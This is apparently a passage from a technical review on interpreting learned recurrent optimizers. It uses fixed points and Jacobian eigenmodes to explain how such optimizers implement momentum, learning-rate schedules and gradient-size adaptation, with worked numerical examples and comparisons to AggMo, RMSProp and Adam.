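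Hannagan also found that displacements from a fixed point can grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues are small. At the typical fixed point, one step could stretch a displacement in some direction by a factor of 3.2, although every displacement eventually died out. For example, suppose the state has two numbers, and each step replaces the first with 0.5 times itself plus 4 times the second, and multiplies the second by 0.4. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, but if the state starts at (0, 1), the first number goes to 4, then 3.6, then 2.4 before fading. In an optimizer where the gradient entered through the second number and the readout used the first, a gradient would have its largest effect one step late. A plot of the eigenvalues would not show this temporary growth, because it depends on the angle between the eigenvectors.

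### Directions that a plot leaves out

Researchers usually display a state with hundreds of entries by projecting it onto its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The 2021 study plots optimizer states this way. A direction with little variation doesn't show up in such a plot, even if it affects the output.

A running balance of positive and negative words cannot explain how a sentiment network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that shuffling the words of each review lowered their best network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so word order mattered. They looked for words that changed the network's sensitivity to the next word. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line attractor for five to ten steps, in directions that the plot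 of the top two components did not show. Adding these effects to simple word-counting models recovered more than 90% of the network's advantage over them.

The same could happen in a learned optimizer. If the state varies by only 0.01 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, both directions change the step equally when the first has ten times the readout weight. The Jacobian includes every direction, so its eigenvalues are a useful check on the plots. But Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the missing effect by measuring how the response to inputs changed away from the fixed points. The equivalent for an optimizer is to compare update functions along real runs.

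### Later tools

Smith and colleagues addressed both the accumulation of errors and the choice of fixed point for a given state. They trained the recurrent network together with a linear model and a small helper network. At each step, the helper network outputs a point to linearize around, and the linear model computes its next state using the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point. Penalties during training keep these points close to fixed points and the linear model's states close to the recurrent network's. On a three-bit memory task, the linear model could follow whole trajectories on its own, whereas ordinary linearization had to restart from the true state at each step.

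The drawback is that joint training can change the network under study. On the memory task, it led to a different arrangement of fixed points than normal training did, even when it started from the normally trained GRU's weights. For a learned optimizer, the analysis might therefore describe a more linear version instead of the original.

Koopman methods look for functions of the state that evolve linearly everywhere, rather than using a separate linear rule at each fixed point. An exact description generally needs infinitely many such functions, so in practice researchers fit a finite matrix. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) recorded the states of a sentiment network and fitted one matrix that predicts each state from the one before. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99, and they linked two of the corresponding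 modes to positive words and two to negative ones. They contrast this with the single dominant mode of the 2019 analysis. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because the 2019 paper noted that several slow modes probably contributed and chose to study only the slowest.

This kind of fit can mislead for optimizers because it uses the recorded states but not the inputs. An optimizer's gradients depend on the parameters it has just changed, and they often shrink slowly as the loss falls. A slow mode in the fitted matrix could therefore come from the loss surface instead of the optimizer's memory. Fixed-point analysis avoids this confusion by holding the gradient constant. Another approach addresses it directly by treating the optimizer and its problem as one coupled system.

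Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, used Koopman theory to find the boundaries between attractors. They trained a neural network to represent a function that is zero on the boundary and grows exponentially as the state moves away from it. The method worked on a recurrent network with 64 units and on a system with cycles but no fixed points, where the ordinary fixed-point search would return nothing useful. It would be useful for an optimizer with several attractors, like the one-unit example with a weight of 1.1. Most of the optimizers in the 2021 study had no such boundary because they had a single global fixed point at zero gradient.

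Trained networks usually store their information near fixed points, but they don't have to. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on the same task tend to share the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. But in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained new networks on three standard memory and decision tasks while penalizing them for resembling a normally trained one. The new networks kept their memories in oscillations. A search still found fixed points, but these were mostly unstable and the networks did not use them directly to store the memory. Finding a fixed point in a learned optimizer is therefore not enough to establish a mechanism, which also requires showing that real runs pass close to the point and that the motion around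 it accounts for the updates.

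## Momentum as a slow mode of the linearized dynamics

The fixed-point method describes momentum more completely than any other mechanism. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that, near a fixed point, one can rewrite a learned optimizer as a momentum rule with a separate velocity for each eigenmode. In three of their four trained networks, one or two of those velocities accounted for most of the optimizer's behavior. The rewriting is algebra and works equally well for an untrained network, so only the eigenvalues and learning rates can provide evidence that meta-training produced momentum.

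### From the Jacobian to a velocity

Near the fixed point h* for a zero gradient, the linear approximation of the state becomes

h(k+1) ≈ h* + J·(h(k) − h*) + b·g(k)

A left eigenvector of J is a row of numbers u_j for which u_j·J = β_j·u_j, where β_j is the eigenvalue. Let v_j = u_j·h be the state's coordinate along this mode, and v_j* its value at the fixed point. Multiplying the whole equation by u_j gives

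v_j(k+1) = v_j* + u_j·J·(h(k) − h*) + (u_j·b)·g(k)

Now replace u_j·J with β_j·u_j, and write α_j for u_j·b, the strength with which the gradient enters the mode:

v_j(k+1) = v_j* + β_j·(v_j(k) − v_j*) + α_j·g(k)

Collecting the constants leaves

v_j(k+1) = β_j·v_j(k) + α_j·g(k) + (1 − β_j)·v_j*

Apart from the constant last term, this is the velocity equation of momentum with the gradient scaled by α_j. It involves no other mode, so if J has a full set of eigenvectors, as almost every matrix does, a network with 256 units has 256 separate velocities, each with its own momentum coefficient β_j.

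The appendix by Maheswaranathan and colleagues has a plus sign inside the bracket, v_j(k) + v_j*. With that sign, a state at the fixed point would generally move away from it under a zero gradient, which contradicts the definition of a fixed point. The sign error changes only the constant, so their conclusion still holds.

### How much each past gradient counts

Measuring v_j from its value at the fixed point removes the constant. The step is then a weighted sum of the velocities:

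Δx(k) = r_1·v_1(k+1) + r_2·v_2(k+1) + …

Here r_j is the readout weight of mode j, which is the change in the step per unit of v_j. The full expression also contains w·h*, the step at the fixed point, but this has to be close to zero, or the parameters would keep drifting after their gradients vanish.

Applying the velocity equation over and over expresses v_j through the gradients alone:

v_j(k+1) = α_j·[g(k) + β_j·g(k−1) + β_j²·g(k−2) + …]

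The initial state adds a term that fades by the same factor β_j per step. A gradient that arrived i steps ago therefore enters the current step with the weight

K(i) = c_1·β_1^i + c_2·β_2^i + …, where c_j = r_j·α_j

The appendix takes α_j alone as the learning rate of mode j, but α_j depends on the length of the eigenvector u_j, which is arbitrary. Doubling u_j doubles v_j and α_j and halves r_j, without changing the optimizer's behavior. In the one-unit optimizer above, the linearized state has an input strength of 1 and a readout weight of −0.1. Storing a tenth of that state would change these values to 0.1 and −1 but give the same steps. Only the product c_j is well defined, and its size is the mode's learning rate, which is 0.1 in both versions.

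*Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022) proves the corresponding result for state space models, which process sequences with a linear dynamical system. The system's response depends only on its eigenvalues and on the product of each mode's input and readout strengths, so one can set every input strength to 1 and rescale the readout to compensate. Comparing a mode with a tuned learning rate makes sense only if the comparison uses this product or an equivalent scaling of the eigenvectors.

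The effective learning rate at the fixed point is the size of K(0), the sum of all the c_j. Moving the state along one mode adds the same amount, r_j·β_j·v_j, to the step for every gradient, so it shifts the update function up or down without changing its slope, just as momentum's template curve shifts.

Even the products can mislead when eigenvectors are nearly parallel. In the earlier two-number example, where a gradient has its largest effect one step late, the weights on past gradients are 0, 4, 3.6, 2.4 and so on. Written as a sum of eigenmodes, the weights are 40·0.5^i − 40·0.4^i. Each mode seems to have a learning rate of magnitude 40, although the optimizer has no immediate response and its largest weight is 4. The sum K(i), which equals w·J^i·b, avoids this problem and can be computed without eigenvectors.

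Maheswaranathan and colleagues use the magnitude of each eigenvalue as its momentum timescale, which is accurate for eigenvalues near the positive real axis. An eigenvalue of −0.9 has the same magnitude as one of 0.9, but its mode weights successive gradients with alternating signs. Under a constant gradient, the −0.9 mode settles at about half its input, while the 0.9 mode settles at ten times its input.

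### Several velocities at once

Researchers had already designed a rule with several velocities by hand. Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Momentum*, wanted the speed of a large β without the oscillations that come with it. Their method, AggMo, keeps K velocities with different settings and moves by their average:

v_j(k+1) = β_j·v_j(k) − g(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) + (γ/K)·[v_1(k+1) + … + v_K(k+1)]

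Here γ is the learning rate. The default has three velocities with β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99, which under a constant gradient reach 1, 10 and 100 times the gradient. The velocity with β = 0.99 speeds up progress along flat directions. When the parameter overshoots a minimum, the other two velocities reverse first and slow it down while the β = 0.99 velocity still pushes it away from the minimum.

To illustrate the benefit on two bowls, suppose the learning rate times the curvature is 0.3 in a steep direction and 0.0003 in a flat one. The table shows how many steps each rule needs in the long run to halve the error at the same learning rate.

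| Rule | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 13 | 224 |
| Momentum, β = 0.99 | 138 | 138 |
| AggMo, β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 | 12 | 124 |

Lucas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on MNIST. The final training loss was 1.39 with AggMo, 1.44 with Adam and 2.51 with ordinary momentum.

Their paper also gives each velocity its own learning rate, which brings AggMo closer to a linearized learned optimizer. A learned optimizer is still more general, because its eigenvalues can be negative or complex and a mode's contribution can have either sign. With two velocities, β = 0 and β = 0.9, and learning rates of γ and 0.9γ, the rule becomes Nesterov momentum, a well-known variant that computes the gradient a little ahead of the current point. (The match is exact if one follows those look-ahead points.)

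With β = 0.9 and learning rate γ, ordinary momentum weights the three newest gradients by γ, 0.9γ and 0.81γ, whereas Nesterov momentum weights them by 1.9γ, 0.81γ and 0.73γ. Both have exactly one slow mode, so a researcher who looked only for slow modes in an eigenvalue plot would call both ordinary momentum. They would miss Nesterov momentum's fast mode, which has a larger learning rate than its slow mode.

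### What would be true of any network

One can object that the result is trivial, because every stable linear system with a full set of eigenvectors outputs a sum of decaying averages of past gradients when driven by gradients. The weights in some of these averages may alternate in sign or oscillate, but the general form follows from linearization regardless of meta-training.

A network can implement momentum in this linearized sense before it can optimize anything. When an untrained GRU's random weights are small, its eigenvalues all lie near 0.5, so the coefficient on a gradient i steps old is roughly K(0)·0.5^i, which is momentum with β = 0.5. The readout weights are also random, so the sign of K(0) is random, and about half of such networks would increase the loss instead of decreasing it.

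*Why Momentum Really Works* shows that gradient descent, momentum, the conjugate gradient method and many other methods all reach their current point by adding weighted past gradients to the starting point. Adam and AdaGrad also fit this form if each parameter may have its own weights.

But the linearized optimizer is a narrow case within that class, because the weight it gives a gradient depends only on the gradient's age. In other optimizers in the class, the weight may also depend on the step at which the optimizer uses the gradient, or on the other gradients in the run. A learning-rate schedule introduces such a dependence, as does any mechanism that scales steps by the recent size of the gradients. We can therefore test the claim that a learned optimizer behaves like momentum by checking whether a fixed set of weights by age reproduces its steps on real runs.

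The label is informative only if meta-training produces three further properties, none of which linearization guarantees. One mode should outweigh the others combined. Its eigenvalue should be well above the untrained network's 0.5 on tasks where a longer memory helps. Its two numbers should be close to the best settings for hand-designed momentum on the same task.

### One or two modes on three tasks, several on MNIST

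On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the optimizer's state always ended at the same fixed point. As runs converged, the variance of the states across test problems fell to zero. Any network with a single attractor should behave this way once exact gradients vanish, so the result is mainly useful for identifying the point to linearize around.

The eigenvalues are more informative. At that fixed point, one or two modes had learning rates that set them apart from the rest. The slow points around it lay roughly along a line, and moving the state along this line shifted the update function up or down, as a change in velocity does under momentum. The 2020 workshop version described a single dominant mode in each network, while the later appendix described one or two.

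The plot of this line for the linear-regression optimizer uses the second and fourth principal components, so a plot of the top component alone might not have shown the mechanism.

Comparing modes one at a time can hide the combined effect of many weak ones. For example, a network of 256 units might have one slow mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, and 255 fast modes, each with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.004. The slow mode's learning rate is 25 times that of any other. Yet if the fast modes all act in the same direction, their immediate responses to a gradient add up to 1.02, about ten times that of the slow mode, and under a constant gradient the two groups contribute about equally. This rule would act much more like Nesterov momentum than like ordinary momentum. Plotting K(i) against the gradient's age would reveal the difference, because with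 a single dominant mode each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

The linear picture also covers only a small part of the state space. The plots that show momentum extend from about −1 to 1 in each direction, while plots in the same projection that show the fixed points for each task's largest gradients extend from about −15 to 15. When gradients stay large, the state moves toward regions where the Jacobian at the central fixed point may describe the dynamics poorly. The momentum account is most reliable later in a run, when gradients are small.

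The MNIST optimizer, by contrast, had no single dominant mode. Its states ended at many different points along a line of fixed points, which the network seems to use to adapt learning rates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted update functions along the four leading eigenvectors at one of these points. Moving along the first, which follows the line, mainly changed the slope of the update function. Moving along the other three shifted the function up or down, and the researchers interpret these three modes, together with some weaker ones, as momentum with several timescales.

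The linear formula cannot capture the first of those effects, a change in slope, because its slope at zero gradient is K(0) for every state. A mode that changes the slope must therefore act through the nonlinear part of the network. Only the remaining modes fit the description of aggregated momentum.

Meta-training on MNIST may have favoured several timescales because a single one suits its problems less well. If all the problems are alike, meta-training can tune β precisely to them. Lucas and colleagues designed AggMo for the opposite case, where the range of curvatures is not known in advance. That range is probably far wider for a convolutional network than for a regression with five parameters. Noise in the MNIST gradients could also be the reason, and comparing the four tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

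### An optimizer that recovered momentum

The strongest evidence comes from an optimizer that Maheswaranathan and colleagues noticed while training GRUs on linear regression. It closely resembled tuned momentum and performed about as well, though it was not the best optimizer on that task.

Each regression problem has five parameters, so each run traces five paths through the optimizer's state space. These paths all converged to one fixed point, and a single principal component explained nearly all of the variance. Moving the state along this component shifted the update function vertically. One eigenvalue of the Jacobian was separated from the rest, and its mode had a slow timescale and a large learning rate.

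That mode's learning rate and momentum setting matched the best values from the authors' random search over momentum settings. The best values also follow from theory. Boris Polyak, who introduced momentum to optimization in 1964, derived the best constant settings for a bowl whose curvatures range from ℓ to L:

α = (2/(√L + √ℓ))²

β = ((√L − √ℓ)/(√L + √ℓ))²

If L = 1 and ℓ = 0.01, the condition number is 100, and the formulas give α ≈ 3.3 and β = (9/11)² ≈ 0.67. The best β rises from 0.27 at a condition number of 10 to 0.88 at 1,000, and reaches the common default of 0.9 at about 1,440.

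The regression problems are random and have different condition numbers, so any single setting is a compromise. Too little momentum slows convergence more than too much. With L = 1, the best settings for a condition number of 100 would take about 670 steps to cut the error a thousandfold on a problem with a condition number of 1,000, where the best settings for that problem would take about 110. The settings for 1,000 would take about 110 steps on the easier problem instead of 35. *Why Momentum Really Works* also points out that the formulas optimize the long-run rate. Meta-training instead rewarded a low average loss over 200 steps. The match with the searched values is the fairer test because the search used the same problems and objective as meta-training.

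Keeping only the dominant mode reduces the optimizer to ordinary momentum, with one number of state per parameter and two settings. On this task, its loss curve matched that of the full GRU almost exactly. The match shows that the weak modes had little combined effect on the loss, which the eigenvalue plots could not establish. The reduction also worked better than the similar experiment on sentiment networks, where the linearized LSTM accumulated errors when it ran on its own predictions. This result is the closest the study comes to a complete account of an optimizer.

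The equivalence holds for gradients of the size these problems produce. Multiplying the loss by a large enough constant would make the single-mode optimizer take proportionally larger steps and diverge, while the GRU would reach its maximum step size.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tracked the Jacobian over 5,000 meta-training steps and found that the learning rate and momentum of its top mode moved towards the theoretical optimum. This answers the triviality objection for this optimizer, since linearization alone does not determine where the eigenvalues should go. Repeating the experiment on regressions with a fixed condition number would test this further. Polyak's formula predicts that the top eigenvalue should settle near 0.27 for a condition number of 10 and near 0.88 for 1,000, if the runs are long enough for the long-run convergence rate to matter.

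Theory gives a reason to expect an optimizer meta-trained on random regressions to learn momentum. Scieur and Pedregosa (2020), in *Universal Average-Case Optimality of Polyak Momentum*, studied the method that minimizes the average error over random bowls. Meta-training also minimizes an average, whereas Polyak's formulas are optimal for the worst case. The average-case method is a form of momentum whose two settings change at every step and depend on the whole distribution of curvatures. Scieur and Pedregosa proved that as the number of steps grows, these settings converge to Polyak's, which depend only on the smallest and largest curvature. The proof requires the smallest curvature to be above zero and the distribution to have no gaps between the smallest and largest.

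In their recipe for large random least-squares problems, the settings quickly approach constants. For a condition number of 100, momentum is 0 on the first step, 0.32 on the second, 0.46 on the third and 0.66 by the tenth, close to its limit of 0.67. The learning rate rises over the same steps from 60% of its final value. A rule with constant settings is therefore nearly optimal for most of a 200-step run, and meta-training could reach it by adjusting a single mode. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the 2021 experiment, because the experiment's problems had only five parameters and the objective was the average loss over the run instead of the final error.

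The same theory allows an optimizer to improve on momentum early in a run, when the best settings are still changing and large losses dominate the meta-objective. With additional meta-training, the learned optimizer began to outperform momentum, and the main analysis uses this better version. Its advantage could come from added velocities, which would suit a mixture of condition numbers, or from weights that change during the run. The eigenvalues at the fixed point can reveal only the added velocities. Looking for changing weights meant examining how the state moves before it reaches that point.

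## Changing the learning rate: schedules, adaptation and differences between layers

In the linear model of momentum, an optimizer has a single learning rate for the whole run. In the trained networks, the learning rate (the slope of the update function) changed during a run and differed between parameters. It can depend on the number of elapsed steps, the size of recent gradients, or the kind of parameter being updated, and a plot of the learning rate from a real run does not separate these causes. For example, RMSProp has no schedule, but if the gradients shrink steadily, its effective learning rate rises at every step and the plot looks like a long warm-up.

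Maheswaranathan and colleagues could look for each cause in turn because they controlled the network's input.

| What drives the change | Test | Sign that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed steps (a schedule) | Start from the trained initial state, feed in only zero gradients, and record the slope at each step | The slope changes although no gradient has arrived |
| Recent gradients (adaptation) | Hold the gradient at one value, find where the state settles, and measure the slope there; repeat for other values | The slope depends on the value held |
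| The parameter's layer or type | Run the optimizer on a real network and average the state trajectories within each layer | The averages separate |

### A clock in the starting state

Meta-training sets the optimizer's initial state along with its weights. If that state is not at the fixed point for zero gradient, it drifts towards the fixed point even when the gradient is zero. This drift, called the autonomous dynamics, is the same in every run, so the state's position along the path can serve as a step counter.

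The drift must not move the parameter. Under a zero gradient the step is w·h(k+1), so the path has to stay in directions that the readout ignores, where w·h = 0. At the same time, the slope of the update function has to change along the path. A linear optimizer cannot do both, because its slope is the same in every state. The network needs something that multiplies the gradient by a function of the state, as in this made-up optimizer with three numbers of state:

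p' = 0.98p

q' = 0.93q

u' = (1 + 2(p − q))·g

Δx = −αu'

Suppose p and q both start at 1. With zero gradients, u' stays at zero and the parameter does not move, but the slope rises from α to 1.88α by step 24, then falls to 1.26α by step 100 and 1.04α by step 200. With only p or only q, the slope could rise or fall but not do one after the other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues likewise found that the autonomous path of the linear-regression optimizer lay in a two-dimensional part of the state space. A GRU can form products like those in this rule because its gates multiply one part of the state by a quantity that depends on the gradient and the rest of the state.

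Along that path, the effective learning rate rose for about 25 steps and then declined roughly linearly. The MNIST optimizer also had a warm-up and a decay. The Rosenbrock and two-moons optimizers showed no clear schedule.

An untrained GRU is unlikely to produce such a slow change. Its eigenvalues are near 0.5, so any displacement of its initial state from the fixed point shrinks to less than 1% of its original size in seven steps. A learning rate that keeps changing for much longer requires slow modes and an initial state displaced along them, and meta-training produces both. How much the schedule helps is less clear. Starting the same network at its fixed point would remove the schedule without changing the weights, so the resulting change in average loss would measure the schedule's value.

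### An unusual schedule for a regression problem

The warm-up is surprising on linear regression. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) computed the best schedule for a large regression problem trained by gradient descent on random batches, adjusting the rate at each of 1,000 steps separately to minimize the final loss. The resulting schedule has no warm-up and stays high and flat for most of the run before dropping sharply.

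For a small image classifier and a language model with 8 million parameters, they searched several families of schedules instead. The best schedules warmed up for 10 to 30% of the run and decayed more gently, even in a family that had neither feature built in. The schedule learned on regression warmed up for 25 of 200 steps, or 12.5% of the run, so it looks more like the best ones for neural networks.

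This does not make it a bad schedule, because the two experiments had different objectives. Naganuma and colleagues explain that the high early rate speeds up progress in the flat directions but makes the steepest ones temporarily unstable, and the late decay then stabilizes them. This also works with exact gradients, for example on a quadratic loss with curvatures of 1 and 0.1. Ten steps of gradient descent at the best constant rate, about 1.82, leave 13% of the error in each direction. Nine steps at a rate of 3 and one at a rate of 1 leave 3.6% of the error in the flat direction and none in the steep one. But before the last step, the error in the steep direction has grown 512-fold. The final loss is therefore much lower than with the constant rate, but the average loss over the run, which was the meta-objective in the 2021 study, is much higher.

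Part of the warm-up may come from momentum. The average-case method of Scieur and Pedregosa, which uses momentum, also begins with a low learning rate. At a condition number of 1,000, near the top of the range in the regression task, it starts at 53% of its final rate and comes within 1% of it after about 20 steps, which is similar in length to the learned warm-up. But its rate never falls again, so it doesn't explain the learned decay. Noise suppression doesn't explain the decay either, because the gradients are exact.

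A learning rate can also warm up and decay without any clock. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) derives such a schedule for optimizers that fix the length of each step, such as Muon and Lion. It assumes that the limit on the curvature depends on Δ, the distance of the current loss from the best possible loss. The rate then takes the form

η(Δ) = Δ/K(Δ)

where K describes how that limit varies. If K were 1 + Δ², for example, the rate would be about 0.1 at Δ = 10, 0.5 at Δ = 1 and 0.1 again at Δ = 0.1. It rises and falls as training progresses, however many steps that takes. In experiments on language models with 124 and 210 million parameters and on an image model, the adaptive warm-up matched or beat the best manually tuned schedule in every configuration.

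A learned optimizer that receives only gradients could follow this kind of progress only through its response to them, and the zero-gradient test would not detect such a response. The Rosenbrock and two-moons results therefore rule out a clear clock, but the learning rate on those tasks may still rise and fall during real runs.

### After the clock runs down

Once the optimizer's state reaches the fixed point, the learning rate stays constant unless gradients push the state away again. In a run of 2,000 steps, ten times as long as the runs it was trained on, the linear-regression optimizer would warm up for 25 steps, finish most or all of its decay by about step 200 and have no schedule for the remaining 1,800. Restarting the optimizer partway through with the current parameters but a fresh state would repeat the warm-up.

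Schedules chosen by people usually stretch with the run, because they are functions of the fraction completed:

α(k) = α₀·φ(k/T)

Here T is the planned number of steps, α₀ is the peak rate and φ is the shape. When Naganuma and colleagues varied T for their language model, the best warm-up stayed at about the same fraction of the run. For a run of 2,000 steps, a warm-up of 12.5% would last 250 steps. The learned clock cannot adjust to the planned length of the run in this way because the network never receives T.

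On a bowl-shaped loss with exact gradients, a small enough constant learning rate keeps reducing the error, so changing the rate during the run matters little. It matters more when the gradients are noisy, because the rate then needs to fall late in the run.

A learned optimizer can keep working on runs longer than those it was trained on. *RNNprop*, the optimizer introduced in *Learning Gradient Descent*, was trained on runs of 100 steps and reduced the loss over 10,000 steps, although it finished slightly behind some traditional methods. It differs from the 2021 networks in several ways, including its inputs, so its success does not show that their clocks would be harmless in longer runs.

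Later training methods used longer runs but still gave more weight to early steps. Huang and colleagues describe a common practice in which the probability of choosing a run length N is proportional to 1/N, so runs of 100 to 200 steps are as common as runs of 1,000 to 2,000. Every run begins from a new random starting point. Their own method saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and often resumes from there, which shifts training to the later steps where failures occur. But they still add an external cosine schedule when they apply the finished optimizers to large models.

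*Celo* (2025) first learns an update rule, then freezes it and learns a scheduler that controls the step size. Training both at once quickly led to overfitting on the training tasks. With the scheduler, *Celo* reached lower final losses than Adam on unseen tasks. Its successor, *Celo2*, has the user set the schedule and attributes *Celo*'s failure on large-scale tasks to the learned scheduler. VeLO, a much larger learned optimizer from 2022, is given the planned run length at the start.

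These newer systems show that schedules transfer poorly enough for designers to handle them separately. But the systems differ too much from a GRU with a hidden clock to show that the clock caused any particular failure.

### Fixed points along an S-shaped curve

To study adaptation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the fixed-point search with the gradient held at nonzero values across the range that each task produces. On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, each value gave one fixed point, which was an attractor. In a two-dimensional projection, the points formed an S-shaped curve, with the zero-gradient fixed point in the middle and the points for large positive and large negative gradients at opposite ends.

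If a parameter receives large gradients of the same sign for several steps, its state moves towards a tail. The update function is shallower there, so the effective learning rate is lower. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the rate recovers.

RMSProp also lowers the rate after large gradients, but by a different formula. Under a constant gradient G, its running average settles at G², and the slope of its update function at zero is

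α/(√0.9·|G|) ≈ 1.05α/|G|

A gradient ten times as large gives a tenth of the learning rate, with no upper or lower limit on the rate. A GRU cannot follow this law over an unlimited range. The GRU's fixed point approaches the one in the middle of the S as the gradient goes to zero, and the slope there is finite. As the gradient grows without limit, the bounded state approaches a limiting position, where the slope usually has a different finite value.

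The table compares RMSProp at α = 0.01 with the one-unit optimizer from the discussion of fixed points, after each has settled under a constant gradient. The one-unit optimizer updates its state by h' = tanh(0.9h + g) and the parameter by Δx = −0.1h'.

| Gradient held at | One-unit rate | One-unit step | RMSProp rate | RMSProp step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.0097 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
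| 1 | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.0105 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.00105 | 0.01 |

As gradients grow a thousandfold, RMSProp's rate falls a thousandfold, while the one-unit rate falls by about half. The trained networks have many more units and can vary their rates more widely, but still within limits. On Rosenbrock, the plotted gradients run from 0.001 to 1,000, a range over which RMSProp's rate would change a millionfold. The learned optimizer's rates all lie between 0 and 0.002, and the lowest is close to the best rate for momentum. Momentum could not do well on this task with a rate a million times smaller than 0.002, so the learned rates must cover a far narrower range than RMSProp's.

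*Learning Gradient Descent* suggests classifying such rules by how their steps change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. The steps of gradient descent and momentum grow by the same factor, while those of RMSProp and Adam stay the same. The one-unit optimizer falls in between. Its step becomes about five times as long when a constant gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.1, but only about 5% longer when the gradient rises from 1 to 10. A learned rule of this kind is therefore tuned to the gradient sizes of its own task. *RNNprop* avoids this dependence by dividing each gradient by a running measure of its size before passing it to the network.

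### Does the state record size or direction?

Adam is hand-designed, but its fixed points also depend on the gradient and form a curve with two arms. Under a constant gradient G, its average gradient m settles at G and its average squared gradient s settles at G², so the fixed points trace the parabola s = m² as G varies. Moving out along either arm makes Adam's update function shallower, as moving along its S-shaped curve does for the learned optimizer.

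Adam and the learned optimizer represent the gradient differently in their states. Adam stores direction in m and size in s, and both arms of the parabola reach the same large values of s. The tails of the learned optimizer's S lie in opposite directions. Displacement along the S seems to encode sign and size together, and the network's nonlinearity then lowers the learning rate at both ends, as the single tanh does in the one-unit example.

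This is why the one-unit optimizer's learning rate stayed high under alternating gradients, whereas a rule that squares its gradients slows down as much under alternating gradients as under constant ones. A learned optimizer with only a signed memory would not slow down when a parameter bounces across a narrow valley, which is one of the situations where slowing down is most useful.

The S-curve doesn't show whether the trained networks have this weakness, because it was computed for constant gradients and displayed in only two dimensions. Another dimension of the 256-unit state could easily track gradient size regardless of sign. Feeding the network gradients of fixed size and alternating sign, then measuring the slope, would show whether the weakness exists.

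The S-curve and the lower rates in its tails may come partly from the architecture, because an untrained GRU also has different fixed points for different gradients and its units also saturate. Better evidence for learning is that the rates vary over very different ranges of gradient size on different tasks, about 0.1 to 10 on linear regression and 0.0001 to 0.1 on two moons. Repeating the sweep on untrained networks would show how much of the curve comes from meta-training.

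### Why the lowest rates match momentum's

On each of the three tasks, the lowest learning rate along the S-curve was close to the best tuned rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues hypothesize that because momentum uses one rate throughout, that rate has to be low enough to avoid divergence when a rare large gradient occurs. A learned optimizer can use the low rate when gradients are large and raise it when they are small. They suggest that this partly explains the learned optimizer's better performance.

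The hypothesis fits the Rosenbrock function well, because many places with very large gradients are also sharply curved. It fits linear regression less directly, because the loss is a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. A learning rate that is stable near the bottom is also stable high on the sides, so large gradients alone do not cause divergence.

This explanation could still hold across regression problems. A randomly drawn problem with high curvature tends to produce large gradients, so gradient size gives some information about the problem, which a learned optimizer can use to choose a learning rate. Momentum has to use a rate that suits the steepest problems in the set. On this account, the benefit comes from telling problems apart, and rare large gradients within a run matter less.

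The comparison also leaves out how long past gradients continue to affect each optimizer's steps. With a constant gradient of 1, momentum with a learning rate of 0.001 and β = 0.9 eventually takes steps of 0.01, and so does momentum with a learning rate of 0.002 and β = 0.8. A learned optimizer with twice momentum's learning rate therefore doesn't necessarily take larger steps overall.

Adding gradient clipping to momentum and retuning it would test the original hypothesis. If occasional large gradients limit momentum's learning rate, clipping should allow a higher one, especially on Rosenbrock.

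Adaptation might also explain why the linear-regression optimizer has a decaying schedule even though its gradients are exact. As a run converges, the gradients shrink and the state returns to the middle of the S, which raises the learning rate, while the clock lowers it. The two effects may partly cancel, so the rate during a real run might change less than either test suggests. Recording the slope along real runs, with and without the displaced initial state, would show the combined effect.

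### A line of learning rates on MNIST

The MNIST optimizer instead changes its learning rate using a line of fixed points at zero gradient, along which the slope of the update function varies greatly. Its state can stay where earlier gradients left it, so each parameter can keep its own learning rate for a long time. In the optimizers for the other three tasks, the effect of past gradients on the state fades once the gradients stop, and the learning rate returns to a single value.

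AdaGrad can do the same, because its sum of squared gradients also has a line of fixed points. But each new gradient can only increase the sum and lower the rate. A GRU's state need not move in only one direction along a line of fixed points, so the learned optimizer could in principle raise a rate again.

A long memory would help with noisy gradients, because estimating their typical size takes many batches. It would also help if a network's parameters need different learning rates throughout training. MNIST has both features, so the comparison of four tasks cannot show which feature led meta-training to the line.

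The points on the line are only approximate fixed points. If the eigenvalue along the line were 0.999 instead of 1, a displacement would keep 82% of its size after 200 steps but less than 1% after 5,000. A parameter's learning rate could then seem stable over a short run but drift towards a common value over a long one. This drift, like the clock running down, could make the optimizer behave differently on runs longer than those it was trained on.

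### Biases, weights and layers

The MNIST optimizer also uses different learning rates for different parts of the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues grouped the network's parameters by layer and type, then averaged the optimizer's state trajectories within each group. The average trajectories differed between groups, with lower learning rates for biases than for weights and higher rates for later layers than for earlier ones. The researchers suspect that these differences arise because the groups settle at different places along the line of fixed points.

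They stress that the result is correlative, not causal. The optimizer receives only gradients, so two parameters with the same sequence of gradients would have exactly the same states and learning rates, even if one were a bias in the first layer and the other a weight in the last.

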